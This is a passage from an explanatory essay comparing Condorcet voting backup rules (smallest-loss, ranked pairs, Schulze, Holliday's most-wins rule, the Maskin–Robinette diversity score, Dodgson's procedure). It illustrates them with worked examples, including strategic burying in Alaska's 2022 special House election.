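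But this applies only to the weaker tactic. Naming one candidate takes half a vote from the traditional Republican on each ballot, while ranking the Democrat second takes a whole vote. If all 39% did that, the totals would be 119 for the Democrat, 99 for the Trump-backed candidate and 82 for the traditional Republican. The traditional Republican would be eliminated, and the Trump-backed candidate would beat the Democrat by 60 to 40. The tactic would work if 23 of the 39 used it, but if only 21 did, the Democrat would win. Foley calls for more research on strategic voting, but the German survey data already count against him, because groups of voters could manipulate total vote runoff far more often than instant runoff.

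## Rules based on the size and number of defeats

Black's method and total vote runoff add up a candidate's results in every contest, so a landslide over one rival can make up for a defeat by another. Other backup rules compare the size of the defeats or the number each candidate suffers. Condorcet's own rule for three candidates uses the size of the defeats.

### Condorcet's answer for three candidates

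Condorcet wrote in 1785 that when the three majority views in a three-candidate election contradict each other, the two views with the largest majorities should determine the result. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, quote the passage and consider it unambiguous. His instructions become vague only with four or more candidates.

On the 100 ballots, the weakest majority is C over A. Setting it aside leaves A over B and B over C, so A wins. In a three-way cycle, every candidate loses exactly once, so following Condorcet's instruction means electing the candidate with the smallest loss. Here, A lost by 8 votes, B by 10 and C by 30.

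The smallest-loss rule, also called minimax, extends this idea to any number of candidates by electing the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Brandt and colleagues list six other rules, including Dodgson's and Young's, that always agree with it when there are three candidates.

Nanson's method also elects the candidate with the narrowest defeat in a three-way cycle. With three candidates, it resembles Maskin and Sen's runoff. Each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, and every candidate with more points than there are voters goes to a runoff. On the 100 ballots, A and B each get more than 100 points, and A wins the runoff.

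The two rules can elect different candidates when only one passes the threshold. Nanson's method elects that candidate immediately, while Maskin and Sen's runoff adds a second finalist, who may beat the candidate with the smallest loss.

### Why three candidates point to the smallest loss

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two candidates that meets three conditions. It must treat all voters equally, it must treat both candidates equally, and when a voter switches to a candidate who is winning or tied, that candidate must win alone. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, keep versions of these conditions for three candidates and add four more:

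- Positive involvement: an extra voter who ranks a winning candidate first cannot make that candidate lose.
- Near immunity to spoilers: if A would be the only winner without B in the race, and a majority prefers A to B, then B's entry cannot make A lose unless B wins.
- Homogeneity: doubling every ballot cannot make a winner lose.
- Block preservation: adding one ballot with each possible ranking cannot make a winner lose.

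Holliday and Pacuit prove that in three-candidate elections any rule that meets all the conditions must choose a candidate with the smallest loss. The theorem still holds if Condorcet consistency replaces the condition about spoilers.

Positive involvement prevents a Condorcet method from electing B or C on the 100 ballots. Suppose the method elects C, as Condorcet–Hare does, and 11 more voters arrive who rank C, B, A. B now beats A by 56 to 55 and C by 65 to 46, so B is the Condorcet winner, and C loses because of voters who ranked C first. If the method instead elects B, as Black's method does, adding nine voters who rank B, A, C to the original 100 makes B lose in the same way, because A then beats both B and C by 55 to 54.

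Under the smallest-loss rule, this can't happen to A. Each new voter who ranks A first reduces A's worst loss by one, and no rival's worst loss can fall by more than one, so A still wins. On these ballots, any Condorcet method that meets positive involvement must elect A.

In some other cycles, positive involvement rules out only one candidate, so the proof needs a further condition. Brandt and colleagues use participation, under which no voter gets a better result by staying at home. Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet method can satisfy participation with four or more candidates. With three, some methods can, and Brandt and colleagues prove that any Condorcet method that does so, and that is unaffected by doubling the ballots, must choose a candidate with the smallest loss. If the rule must also be continuous, meaning that a small group of voters can break ties in a huge electorate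 but do no more, only the smallest-loss rule itself remains.

Total vote runoff and Maskin and Sen's 2016 runoff can both fail participation. In an election with 200 voters, A beats B by 60 votes, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 16. Both rules eliminate B, and C then beats A. If 21 more voters arrive who rank B first, C second and A last, the margins become 39 for A over B, 41 for B over C and 37 for C over A. Both rules now eliminate C, which has the least aggregate support, and A beats B. By voting, the 21 have changed the winner from their second choice to their last. The smallest-loss rule elects A both times.

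These results are a strong argument for the smallest-loss rule, but they leave out strategic voting. In the German survey data, some group could manipulate the smallest-loss rule in about 15% of elections, against 2% for Condorcet–Hare. A supporter of Condorcet–Hare can reply that turning out can hurt a voter's favourite only when there is a cycle or nearly one, which is rare, while supporters of a losing candidate can try to bury a Condorcet winner in any election. On the other hand, turning out can hurt voters even when everyone votes honestly.

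### Margins or votes against

When some voters leave candidates off their ballots, the size of a defeat can mean either the margin or the number of votes against the loser. Holliday and Pacuit argue for margins because counting votes against violates positive involvement, the principle that adding voters who rank a winning candidate first should not make that candidate lose. For example, suppose 11 voters rank A, B, C; six rank B, C, A; one ranks C, A, B; and six name only C. Then A beats B 12–6, B beats C 17–7, and C beats A 13–11. If the rule elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, B wins when size means votes against. But if three more voters rank B, A, C, then A beats both B and C, and B loses. When size means margin, A wins with or without the extra voters.

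Suppose the candidate with the smallest defeat wins, and A beats B by 12 to 6, B beats C by 17 to 7, and C beats A by 13 to 11. If defeats are measured by margin, A wins, having lost by only 2 votes. If they are measured by the number of votes against the loser, B wins, because 12 voters preferred A to B, while 13 preferred C to A and 17 preferred B to C. But if three more voters then rank B first, A second and C third, B loses under this second measure, because A now beats both B (12 to 9) and C (14 to 13).

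### Agreement ends at four candidates

With four candidates, rules that always agree on three can elect different people. Suppose 100 voters produce these results:

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | X by 10, Y by 4 | Z by 6 | 6 |
| X | Z by 8, Y by 2 | W by 10 | 10 |
| Y | Z by 12 | W by 4, X by 2 | 4 |
| Z | W by 6 | Y by 12, X by 8 | 12 |

The smallest-loss rule elects Y, whose worst defeat is by 4.

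Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts Y over Z, W over X and X over Z. It rejects Z over W, because W already ranks above X and X above Z. It then accepts W over Y and X over Y, so the final order is W, X, Y, Z, and W wins.

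Markus Schulze's method, which the Debian software project uses for its internal votes, also counts indirect victories. A path is a chain of wins from one candidate to another, and its strength is the smallest margin in the chain. Under the rule in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), a candidate loses if a rival's strongest path to that candidate is stronger than the candidate's strongest path to the rival. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) gives an example in which *b* beats *a* by 4, but *a* beats *c* by 12 and *c* beats *b* by 10. The path from *a* to *b* through *c* has strength 10, so it outweighs *b*'s direct win over *a*.

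In the table, Y beats Z by 12 and Z beats W by 6, so Y has a path of strength 6 to W. W's strongest path to Y is its direct win by 4. Y also has a path of strength 6 to X, through Z and W, while X's strongest path to Y has strength 4. Y's direct win over Z is stronger than any path from Z to Y, so Schulze's method elects Y.

All three rules elect A on the 100 ballots, and supporters of each can cite Condorcet. The theorems about three candidates don't help to choose between them here. Holliday and Pacuit compare the rules for any number of candidates. The smallest-loss rule satisfies positive involvement and immunity to spoilers however many candidates there are. Ranked pairs fails both with four candidates, and Schulze's method fails positive involvement with four and immunity to spoilers with five.

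With four candidates, voting can backfire even under the smallest-loss rule. Darlington discusses an example by Hannu Nurmi with 19 voters: five rank D, B, C, A; four rank B, C, A, D; three rank A, D, C, B; three rank A, D, B, C; and four rank C, A, B, D. The worst losses are 7 for A, 3 for B, 5 for C and 9 for D, so B wins. If three of the four voters who rank C, A, B, D stay at home, the worst losses become 4 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 6 for D. A then wins, and the three absent voters prefer A to B.

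### Electing the candidate who loses to everyone

More seriously, the smallest-loss rule can elect a candidate whom a majority ranks last. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, is added to the 100 ballots, and 49 voters rank D first while the other 51 rank D last. D loses to A, B and C by 51 to 49 each. D's worst loss is therefore by 2 votes, compared with 8 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C, so the rule elects D.

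This happens because the rule compares only the candidates' worst defeats. A, B and C all beat D, but each loses to another member of the cycle by more than D loses to anyone. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method always choose from the top cycle, and here both elect A.

A polarised electorate could produce these ballots. If A, B and C belong to a party with 51 voters and D is the only candidate of a party with 49, the larger party loses the seat because it ran three candidates. If it had run any two of them, one would have beaten both the other and D.

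Darlington defends this result with the example of a village choosing where to put a new park or road. Three candidates for mayor each back a different site. A fourth, D, wants to study the question further but has an unpopular position on the size of the police force. Among 605 voters, D loses to each rival by a single vote, while the other three beat one another in a cycle, by 201, 201 and 203 votes. One changed ballot would be enough to make D the Condorcet winner, but each rival would need more than 100. Darlington thinks it would be absurd for D to lose because a sick child or a flat tire kept one voter at home.

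Darlington also simulated 8 million elections with three to 10 candidates and found only two in which the smallest-loss winner lost to every other candidate. The simulation used random data, so it is weak evidence about an electorate divided into two nearly equal parties. The failure would still be rare there, because it requires a cycle within the larger party whose margins all exceed that party's lead.

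The argument from closeness is better than the argument from rarity, but it proves less than Darlington wants. It shows that D came very close to beating everyone, but not why disagreement about A, B and C among the 51 voters who ranked D last should give D the office. An obvious repair is to apply the smallest-loss rule only to members of the top cycle, which would elect A on the 100 ballots with D added. But Holliday and Pacuit point out that the repaired rule fails positive involvement with four candidates, so it lacks one of the main reasons for preferring the smallest-loss rule.

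### Most wins, then the smallest loss

Wesley Holliday's proposal in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* avoids electing such a candidate. It elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins and, if several tie, the one with the smallest loss. Holliday designed it for general elections with four candidates, like Alaska's, and wanted voters to understand it easily. The paper quotes the writer William Poundstone's remark that Condorcet supporters scare off people without Ph.D.s when they start to explain their methods.

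An election with four candidates has six pairwise contests. If nobody wins three, the leaders must have two wins and one loss each, so the tiebreak compares the sizes of their single defeats. On the 100 ballots, A, B and C have one win each, and A wins the tiebreak. In the election with W, X, Y and Z, W and X have two wins each. W lost by 6 and X by 10, so W wins.

The smallest-loss rule elects Y instead. W's one loss by 6 and Y's two losses by 4 and 2 are those in Holliday's example of how measures of closeness conflict: W needs fewer results reversed to beat everyone, but Y needs fewer new supporters. Holliday begins with a condition that both measures satisfy and lets four others settle the cases it leaves open:

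- Proximity to Condorcet: suppose improving one of A's margins by some amount would make A the Condorcet winner, while improving all of B's margins by that amount would not make B one. Then B cannot be the only winner.
- Independence of Irrelevant Defeats: a change in the margin between two other candidates cannot turn a win for A into a win for B.
- Win Monotonicity: suppose A wins, and then one of A's victories and one of B's victories over somebody other than A grow by the same amount. A must still win.
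- Win Dominance: B cannot be the only winner if A beats B and also beats everyone B beats, by at least as large a margin as B does.
- Rare Ties: if no two margins are equal, there is only one winner.

For elections with up to four candidates and no two equal margins, the theorem shows that any rule that depends only on the margins and meets all five conditions must elect the same candidate as Holliday's rule.

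The smallest-loss rule meets every condition except Win Dominance. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on that condition, which Holliday considers the least compelling of the five. Win Dominance can exclude a candidate with tiny losses because another candidate has stronger victories. Anyone who thinks small losses matter more than large victories has no reason to accept it.

Combined with the other conditions, Win Dominance also excludes some candidates whom nobody dominates. In the example, Y beats only Z, by a margin of 12. X beats both Y and Z, but its margin over Z is only 8, so it doesn't dominate Y. W doesn't dominate Y either, because it loses to Z. Win Dominance alone therefore doesn't rule out Y.

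But suppose Y wins and X's margin over Z then rises to 14. X now dominates Y, so Y can't win. Proximity to Condorcet rules out X and Z, because their worst losses are larger than W's only loss, so W must win. But only the contest between X and Z changed, and Independence of Irrelevant Defeats doesn't allow that change to move the victory from Y to W. Y therefore can't have won in the first place.

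Barring only candidates who lose to everyone would be a weaker condition and much easier to accept. It would exclude D in the example with two parties, but it wouldn't by itself exclude Y, who beats Z by the largest margin in the table. Holliday's rule also gives little weight to the size of the leaders' defeats. If Z had beaten W by 40 and W had beaten X by 42, W would still win, even though Y lost by only 4 and 2. The better argument for the proposal is practical, since most people already understand league tables that rank teams by wins.

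A rule could also hold a runoff between the two candidates with the most wins. Holliday considers and rejects a variant that has this effect when exactly two candidates tie for the most wins. Suppose the results in the table stay the same except that Z beats W by 10 and W beats X by 6. W and X still have two wins each, and W would win the runoff. But if Y had not run, the other three would have formed a cycle, and X would have won because X had the smallest loss. X also beats Y, so Y is a spoiler for X. If the rule instead compares the losses of W and X, X wins whether or not Y runs.

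### The extension to five candidates

With five candidates, everyone can have two wins and two losses, so a tiebreak must specify which loss counts. In Holliday's example, A loses by 6 and 2, B loses by 4 and 4, and everyone else loses by larger margins. An earlier version of the proposal compared worst losses and would elect B. The new version compares each candidate's smallest loss and elects A. A shift of 3 in the margin of A's smallest loss would give A a third win and an outright lead.

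To prove that this is the only suitable rule for up to five candidates, Holliday adds immunity to spoilers and replaces Proximity to Condorcet with a matching condition about closeness to having more wins than anyone else. Holliday acknowledges that the new condition presupposes that a candidate with the most wins should be elected. It also changes the standard of closeness. In the example, A is closer than B to having the most wins, even though B needs only five new supporters to become a Condorcet winner and A needs seven.

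The two versions differ only when all five candidates have two wins each, which is extremely unlikely. The main argument for the new version is therefore that "the smallest loss" is easier to explain than "the smallest worst loss".

### Aggregate support as the tiebreak

An older rule also elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins but breaks ties by aggregate support. Holliday attributes it to Michael Dummett, Dasgupta and Maskin, and Foley. On the 100 ballots, it elects B, who has the most aggregate support.

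In a three-way cycle this rule gives the same result as Black's method, so it fails positive involvement in the same way. It also fails immunity to spoilers. Suppose a fourth candidate, E, is added to the 100 ballots and loses to A by 65 to 35 and to B and C by 51 to 49. A, B and C now have two wins each, and their summed margins are 32, 22 and −20, so A wins. B would have won without E, and a majority prefers B to E. A wins only because it beat E, the weakest candidate, by more than B did. If the smallest loss is used as the tiebreak instead, A wins with or without E.

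The smallest-loss and Borda tiebreaks can also produce the same winner. In the cycle of Gore, Bush and Nader that Dasgupta and Maskin use to show that majority rule can fail to give a winner, Gore has both the smallest loss and the highest Borda score.

Dasgupta and Maskin's *Scientific American* article proposes, near the end, electing the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaking ties by Borda score. Warren Smith, a campaigner for range voting, is wrong to say in *Flaws in Dasgupta and Maskin's Scientific American article* that they never specified a voting system, and to guess that they meant Black's. Their rule differs from Black's method in larger fields, such as the six-candidate election, where Black's method elects D and theirs elects A.

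Smith is right, though, that under Black's method an honest vote can produce a worse result than staying at home. The rule that Dasgupta and Maskin did propose has the same defect.

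## A rule designed against strategic voting: the diversity score

Voters who prefer a rival to the Condorcet winner are a minority and already rank that rival higher, so they cannot reverse that pairwise contest. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the general result that no voter or group can gain by misreporting as long as the ballots still have a Condorcet winner. To gain, a group has to create a cycle by falsely ranking the Condorcet winner below a third candidate. The backup rule then determines whether the group gains, and Eric Maskin and Robbie Robinette designed one to prevent this.

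### Burying Begich

Foley and Maskin illustrate the problem with Alaska's special House election of August 2022. They round the ballot shares to the percentages below. The last column shows what happens if 12% of voters, whose true ranking is Peltola, Begich, Palin, swap their last two choices.

| First choice | Second choice | Actual ballots | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palin | Begich | 18% | 18% |
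| Palin | none | 11% | 11% |
| Palin | Peltola | 2% | 2% |
| Begich | Palin | 14% | 14% |
| Begich | none | 6% | 6% |
| Begich | Peltola | 8% | 8% |
| Peltola | Begich | 25.5% | 13.5% |
| Peltola | none | 13% | 13% |
| Peltola | Palin | 2.5% | 14.5% |

On the actual ballots, Begich beats Palin by 53.5 to 33.5 and Peltola by 46 to 43, and Peltola beats Palin by 49 to 45. The swap changes only the result between Begich and Palin. Palin now beats Begich by 45.5 to 41.5, which creates a cycle.

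All the main backup rules then elect Peltola. If unranked candidates share votes equally, aggregate support is 100.5 for Peltola, 100 for Palin and 99.5 for Begich. Black's method elects Peltola, who has the most. Total vote runoff drops Begich, and Peltola beats Palin. The 2016 Maskin–Sen runoff sends the same two to the final. Condorcet–Hare also drops Begich, who has 28% of first choices to Palin's 31%. Under the smallest-loss rule, Peltola's defeat is by 3 points and the other two lose by 4 each. (If the rule measures a defeat by the votes against the loser instead of the margin, Begich survives, with 45.5 against to Peltola's 46.)

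### The same swap on the exact count

Rounding matters here because the gaps are only half a point of aggregate support and one point of margin. *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) gives the number of ballots of each kind, 188,582 in all. Begich beat Palin by 37,599 votes and Peltola by 8,408, and Peltola beat Palin by 5,240. Rounding favours Peltola in both of her matchups, shrinking Begich's lead over her from 4.5% of the ballots to 3% and increasing her lead over Palin from 2.8% to 4%.

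There were 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first, Begich second and Palin third. The table shows who wins if various numbers of them bury Begich and everyone else votes as before.

| Backup rule | Begich wins | Palin wins | Peltola wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet–Hare | up to 18,799 | never | 18,800 or more |
| Total vote runoff | up to 19,835 | 19,836 to 24,587 | 24,588 or more |
| Smallest-loss rule | up to 21,419 | 21,420 or more | never |
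| Black's method | up to 22,211 | 22,212 or more | never |

If 12% of voters (about 22,630 people) make the swap, then on the exact count Peltola wins under Condorcet–Hare, but Palin, the buriers' last choice, wins under the other three rules in the table. The 2016 runoff gives the same result as total vote runoff if unranked candidates get half votes. If it counts only the preferences voters wrote down, Palin and Peltola reach the final and Peltola wins.

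The primer's example is a weaker argument than it seems against Black's method, the rule it singles out, because no amount of this kind of burying would have elected Peltola under that rule. The example is much more damaging to Condorcet–Hare, which does best in the simulations. That rule protects squeezed centrists like Begich poorly, and 40% of the voters who ranked him behind Peltola could have overturned the result by burying him. The other rules are vulnerable too, because the Condorcet winner still loses if burying elects Palin instead of Peltola.

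### Dropping the candidate with the narrowest range of support

The primer credits this rule to Maskin and Robinette. A candidate's diversity score is the number of different rankings that put that candidate first, counting only rankings that at least 5% of voters cast. If there is no Condorcet winner, officials drop the candidate with the lowest score. If several tie for lowest, they drop the one of those with the fewest first choices. They repeat this until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others.

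After the swap in Alaska, Begich scores 3 because the groups that rank Begich first and Palin, Peltola or nobody second each exceed 5%. Peltola also scores 3, one more than on the actual ballots, because 14.5% now rank Peltola first and Palin second. Palin scores 2, since only 2% rank Palin first and Peltola second. Palin drops out, and Begich beats Peltola by 46 to 43. Begich also wins the exact count, however many of the 47,407 take part.

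The score works here because it tends to find the candidate in the middle. With three candidates on a left–right line, voters whose favourite is at one end rank the middle candidate second, so each end candidate has only one possible complete ranking. Voters who prefer the middle candidate can rank either end second, which allows two. With more candidates, a single-peaked voter ranks outwards from the favourite, each time choosing the nearest remaining candidate on one side or the other. With five candidates, this allows six rankings for the middle candidate, four for each candidate next to the middle and one for each end candidate. Ballots that name only one candidate can add one ranking to each total.

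An end candidate's supporters can make up a second choice, as Peltola's do, and bring their candidate's score level with the middle candidate's. The other end candidate then has the lowest score and is eliminated. But the supporters were relying on that candidate to beat the middle one, so the middle candidate wins.

### What Maskin and Robinette prove

In *Election Methods and Strategic Voting*, Maskin and Robinette (2024) assume that every voter's true ranking is single-peaked on the same line. They also assume fullness, which means that every possible single-peaked ranking is the true ranking of some voters. Finally, they assume that the members of a group that votes strategically all submit the same false ranking. They prove that no such group gains if it assumes that the true preferences form a full single-peaked set. They note that this is weaker than strategy-proofness, because an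 honest ballot may not be the best reply to other people's dishonest ones.

Their example has Sanders on the left, Bloomberg in the centre and Trump on the right. Of 100 voters, 46 rank Sanders, Bloomberg, Trump; 20 rank Bloomberg, Sanders, Trump; five rank Bloomberg, Trump, Sanders; and 29 rank Trump, Bloomberg, Sanders. Bloomberg is the Condorcet winner.

The proof for three candidates has two cases. In the first, an end candidate such as Sanders is the Condorcet winner. This requires a majority of first choices, because anyone who puts Bloomberg or Trump first prefers Bloomberg to Sanders, and such a majority can't be overturned. In the second, Bloomberg is the Condorcet winner, and Sanders's supporters have two false rankings worth trying. If they rank Sanders first, Trump second and Bloomberg third, Sanders's score rises to 2, so Trump drops out and Bloomberg beats Sanders. If they rank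 Trump first, Sanders second and Bloomberg third, Trump's score rises instead, and Sanders drops out.

Maskin, in *Some candidates for reforming elections*, a newsletter article of July 2024, calls this the only voting system that is immune in this way. The working paper's claim is more careful and has three parts:

- Suppose another rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever preferences are single-peaked, and also resists strategic voting whenever they are single-peaked and full. That rule must pick the same winner as theirs after any deviation from honest voting.
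- Any rule that treats voters equally and candidates equally, and resists strategic voting on full single-peaked preferences, must elect the Condorcet winner when people vote honestly.
- No rule that treats voters and candidates equally, and never elects someone whom every voter ranks below the same rival, can resist strategic voting on any wider set of preferences.

The argument for the first part starts with some of Sanders's supporters burying Bloomberg. If the rule then elects Sanders, their strategy works. If it elects Trump, some of Trump's supporters could get their favourite by casting the same false ballots, since the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. The rule must therefore elect Bloomberg to prevent both.

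### The cutoff and the short ballots

The 2024 version of the rule had no cutoff and stopped only when a candidate had a majority of first choices. Taken literally, it lets a few stray ballots decide who is eliminated. In the Sanders example, two such ballots, one ranking Sanders, Trump, Bloomberg and the other Trump, Sanders, Bloomberg, would give all three candidates a score of 2. Bloomberg would then be eliminated for having the fewest first choices, even though nobody had voted strategically. The primer fixes this by checking for a Condorcet winner first and ignoring small groups.

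The March 2025 draft sets the repair's cutoff at 5%, "chosen empirically" from ballots in Alaska and Maine. The version that Foley and Maskin (2025) published in July uses 4%, with the same explanation. By Clelland's count, any cutoff between about 1.94% and 5.98% would have protected Begich against the swap. At 6%, the group that ranked only Begich falls 25 ballots short. Begich's score drops to 2, tied with Palin's, Begich has fewer first choices, and Peltola wins. Foley's tally of the same election, which leaves out hand-counted ballots, puts that group 57 ballots above the 6% line. With a cutoff fitted to two states, the winner of an election elsewhere could easily depend on a similarly small number of ballots.

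If the score counts ballots that name one candidate as a separate ranking, a candidate can lose because some supporters filled in more of their ballots. Suppose Peltola's supporters had buried Begich, and 1,861 of the 11,290 people who ranked only Begich had added a second choice. The group ranking only Begich would have fallen below the 5% cutoff, and Begich would have lost. Leaving one-candidate ballots out of the score would be safer in Alaska. After the burying, the scores would be 2 for Begich, 2 for Peltola and 1 for Palin, and any cutoff from 2% to 8% would work.

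Short ballots can also produce a cycle, even when every voter's preferences fit the left–right line. Maskin and Robinette say that this can't happen if complete single-peaked rankings outnumber the short ballots, but that condition isn't strong enough. Suppose 44 voters rank Trump, Bloomberg, Sanders; 16 rank Bloomberg, Sanders, Trump; five rank Bloomberg, Trump, Sanders; 20 rank Sanders, Bloomberg, Trump; and 15 name only Sanders. Trump beats Bloomberg by 44 to 41, Bloomberg beats Sanders by 65 to 35, and Sanders beats Trump by 51 to 49, although 85 of the 100 ballots are complete. The diversity score gives a good result here, because Trump scores 1 and drops out, the others score 2, and Bloomberg then wins. But this depends on the five voters who rank Trump second. If they had ranked Sanders second, Bloomberg would also have scored 1 and dropped out, and Sanders would have won.

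The middle candidate can't count on a higher score, either. Alaska's regular House election in November 2022 had the same three main candidates, and Peltola was the Condorcet winner. By Clelland's figures, all three score 2 with either cutoff, because only 2.8% of voters ranked Begich first and Peltola second. If there had been a cycle, first choices would have broken the tie, and the rule would have worked exactly like Condorcet–Hare.

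### Blocs that split their ballots

The assumption that a group submits a single false ranking is essential, as Maskin and Robinette show. If some of Sanders's supporters rank Sanders, Trump, Bloomberg and others rank Trump, Sanders, Bloomberg, they raise both scores. Under the primer's version, 22 of the 46 supporters would be enough if 17 cast the first ballot and five cast the second. Trump then beats Bloomberg by 51 to 49, which completes the cycle. All three candidates score 2, Bloomberg has the fewest first choices, and Sanders beats Trump by 61 to 39.

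Maskin and Robinette think the assumption plausible because strategic voting is hard to coordinate, and putting Trump first is dangerous for people who like Trump least. The danger depends on how far the favourite leads the decoy. Sanders leads Trump by 66 to 34 and can spare five votes. In Alaska, 5,778 of Peltola's supporters would have had to rank Palin first to lift Palin's score to 3, which would have turned Peltola's narrow lead over Palin into a defeat by 91,804 to 85,488. With the 4% cutoff fewer would have been needed, but Palin would still have won. The tactic is a real weakness of the rule, but only when the favourite's lead over the decoy is large enough to survive the lost votes.

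### When voters don't line up

Single-peaked preferences can't produce a cycle, so if complete, honest ballots do produce one, the voters' preferences don't all fit on a single line. The number of rankings behind a candidate is then a poor guide to who is in the middle, so the case for the rule is weakest when everyone has voted honestly.

In the 100-ballot example, all 46 of A's supporters rank A, B, C, and all 19 of B's rank B, C, A. C's supporters split into 26 who rank C, B, A and nine who rank C, A, B, so C scores 2 while A and B each score 1. B drops out because B has fewer first choices than A, and C then beats A by 54 to 46. Yet C loses to B by 30 votes, and 46 voters put C last. B looks much more like a compromise, since only nine voters put B last.

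The result isn't much better if the nine are strategists who really rank C, B, A. Honest ballots would then have made B the Condorcet winner, but by burying B the nine elect C, their favourite. The theorem doesn't cover this case because no voter ranks B, A, C, so fullness fails. If five of B's supporters had voted that way, the same nine false ballots would have made A, the nine's last choice, the Condorcet winner.

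Foley and Maskin accept that a state's choice of this rule over a simpler one should depend partly on how closely its voters' rankings follow a left–right line. Partisan contests for state and federal office suit the rule best. There is no reason to expect a left–right order in a club election or a city council race without party labels, and by the third part of the uniqueness claim, no rule that meets those basic conditions of fairness could offer the same guarantee there. The 5% cutoff is also hard to apply to a large field. With six candidates on a line, there are 32 possible complete single-peaked rankings, but at most 20 groups can each contain 5% of the voters.

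### How much the buriers would have to know

To bury Begich, a campaign would only have to tell supporters to rank Palin second. But it would need to know that Begich was ahead of Peltola, that Peltola was ahead of Palin, and that about two-fifths of the relevant voters would go along. Peltola's lead over Palin was 2.8% of the ballots, a gap that few polls could measure reliably. Under total vote runoff, the campaign would also risk electing Palin if it only partly succeeded. *Preserving Condorcet Winners under Strategic Manipulation* cites several studies that treat voters' ignorance of one another's preferences as a barrier to strategic voting.

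Voters' lack of information doesn't always prevent strategic voting, however. In an abstract in RePEc's *New Economics Papers* (2025), Steven Kivinen and Norovsambuu Tumennasan study rules that pick a median voter's favourite, which no group can manipulate when preferences are single-peaked and everyone is fully informed. They show that groups whose members hold different beliefs can still agree to vote insincerely if they can commit to the agreement. Several groups may also bury at once. In a model from *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020), voters whose second choice has just won as Condorcet winner respond by ranking that candidate last. The apparent Condorcet winner then alternates between two candidates and is the wrong one every other round.

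Evidence from real voters is limited. Foley and Maskin know of no widespread strategic voting in American ranked elections, but they add that nobody has looked closely. Alaska offers one hint. In August, Begich would have won under instant runoff if 2,582 of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin, Begich, Peltola had put him first. By November the August result was public, and some observers wondered whether many Republicans would switch. Clelland finds that they did not, and Begich again finished behind Palin. Switching would not have worked that time, because Peltola had become the Condorcet winner. Still, those voters passed up a simpler tactic than burying. They only had to move their second choice up, while burying would have meant ranking a candidate they disliked above one they could accept.

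## Asking the voters again or drawing lots

Every backup rule described so far picks a winner from the original ballots. Charles Dodgson thought no calculation should settle a cycle. He wanted the voters to discuss it and change their votes if they wished, and to elect nobody if the cycle persisted. Other theorists agree that the ballots don't point to one winner but still want somebody elected, so they propose drawing lots.

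### Dodgson's procedure for a college meeting

Dodgson taught mathematics at Christ Church, an Oxford college, and sat on the Governing Body that voted on its appointments and buildings. In *Voting*, McLean (2019) describes the disputes behind Dodgson's three pamphlets on elections. For an election in December 1873, Dodgson recommended a version of the Borda count. Becker scored 48 points and Baynes 47, but the college elected Baynes after he won a direct vote between the two. Green-Armytage writes in the *Online Appendix to "A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis"* that this may have been a runoff between the two candidates with the highest Borda scores. If so, Christ Church used something very like Maskin and Sen's 2016 rule more than 140 years earlier.

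In 1874, just before a five-hour meeting about a new belfry, Dodgson switched to pairwise votes and kept the Borda count only as a possible fallback. The third pamphlet, *A Method of Taking Votes* (Dodgson 1876), sets out this procedure:

1. Each elector writes down one choice, and "no election" counts as a choice. A choice with an absolute majority wins, unless a formal vote overturns it.
2. If there is none, the chairman reads out the choices without saying who made them, and the electors rank the rest. A choice that beats every other in pairwise contests wins on the same terms.
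3. If the majorities form a cycle, the meeting may debate further. The chairman proposes striking out everything outside the cycle, and announces how many changes of votes each remaining choice needs to beat all the others.
4. Electors may alter their papers. If the cycle disappears, the earlier rules apply again. If it persists and nobody will change anything more, there is no election.

On the 100 ballots, the chairman would announce that A needs five swaps of neighbouring names, B six and C 16. Green-Armytage considers it misleading to name the fewest-swaps rule after Dodgson, who wanted the electors to know these numbers but not to be bound by them. In 1973 Peter Fishburn, an American theorist, turned the numbers into a rule for choosing the winner.

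The announcement would probably lead to some bargaining. If six of A's 46 supporters put B first, B beats everyone and wins. If 16 of B's 19 supporters put C first, C wins. If five of the nine voters who rank C, A, B put A first, A wins. Each of these groups can end the cycle by settling for its second choice, but each would rather another group did so, so the result depends on who gives way first.

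### Why Dodgson preferred no election

Dodgson's main reason was legal. The college's ordinance gave the post to the candidate with the greatest number of votes, and he thought that electing a member of a cycle would invite an appeal from anyone who could name a rival who had beaten the winner. He also distrusted plurality and instant runoff as fallbacks, because each could reject a candidate who was one swap away from beating everyone. When people told him that such cases were too extreme to happen, he remarked that this answer always came instantly and "without any examination of the details".

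He also knew that electors could create a cycle on purpose. He explained that anyone facing a vote between two choices they don't want should vote against the more popular one. He thought this made an election "more of a game of skill than a real test" of opinion. Written rankings reduce the temptation, because electors don't know how the others are voting, and anyone who later contradicts their own ranking in an open vote does so in front of colleagues.

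The ending is the weakest part of the plan. Because "no election" competes like a candidate, the meeting may already have struck it out after A, B and C each beat it. If the cycle then persists, the college still ends up with no election, which majorities like less than any of the three. A committee can accept this because it can take the matter up again at its next meeting, but a state that needs a governor would have a vacancy.

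### Dodgson–Hare for public elections

Green-Armytage adapts the idea to large elections by letting candidates withdraw and by adding an elimination step that guarantees a winner:

1. Voters rank the candidates, and a Condorcet winner takes office.
2. If there is a cycle, officials remove everyone outside the top cycle, and any candidate may withdraw. If one of those left now beats all the others, that candidate wins.
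3. If not, voters rank the remaining candidates on new ballots, and officials again remove outsiders and anyone who withdraws. If the cycle persists, they drop the candidate with the fewest first choices and elect a Condorcet winner if there now is one.
4. They repeat the third step until somebody wins.

A cycle of three candidates requires at most one extra vote. A shorter version also needs only one extra vote for larger cycles, because officials apply Smith–IRV to the second set of ballots.

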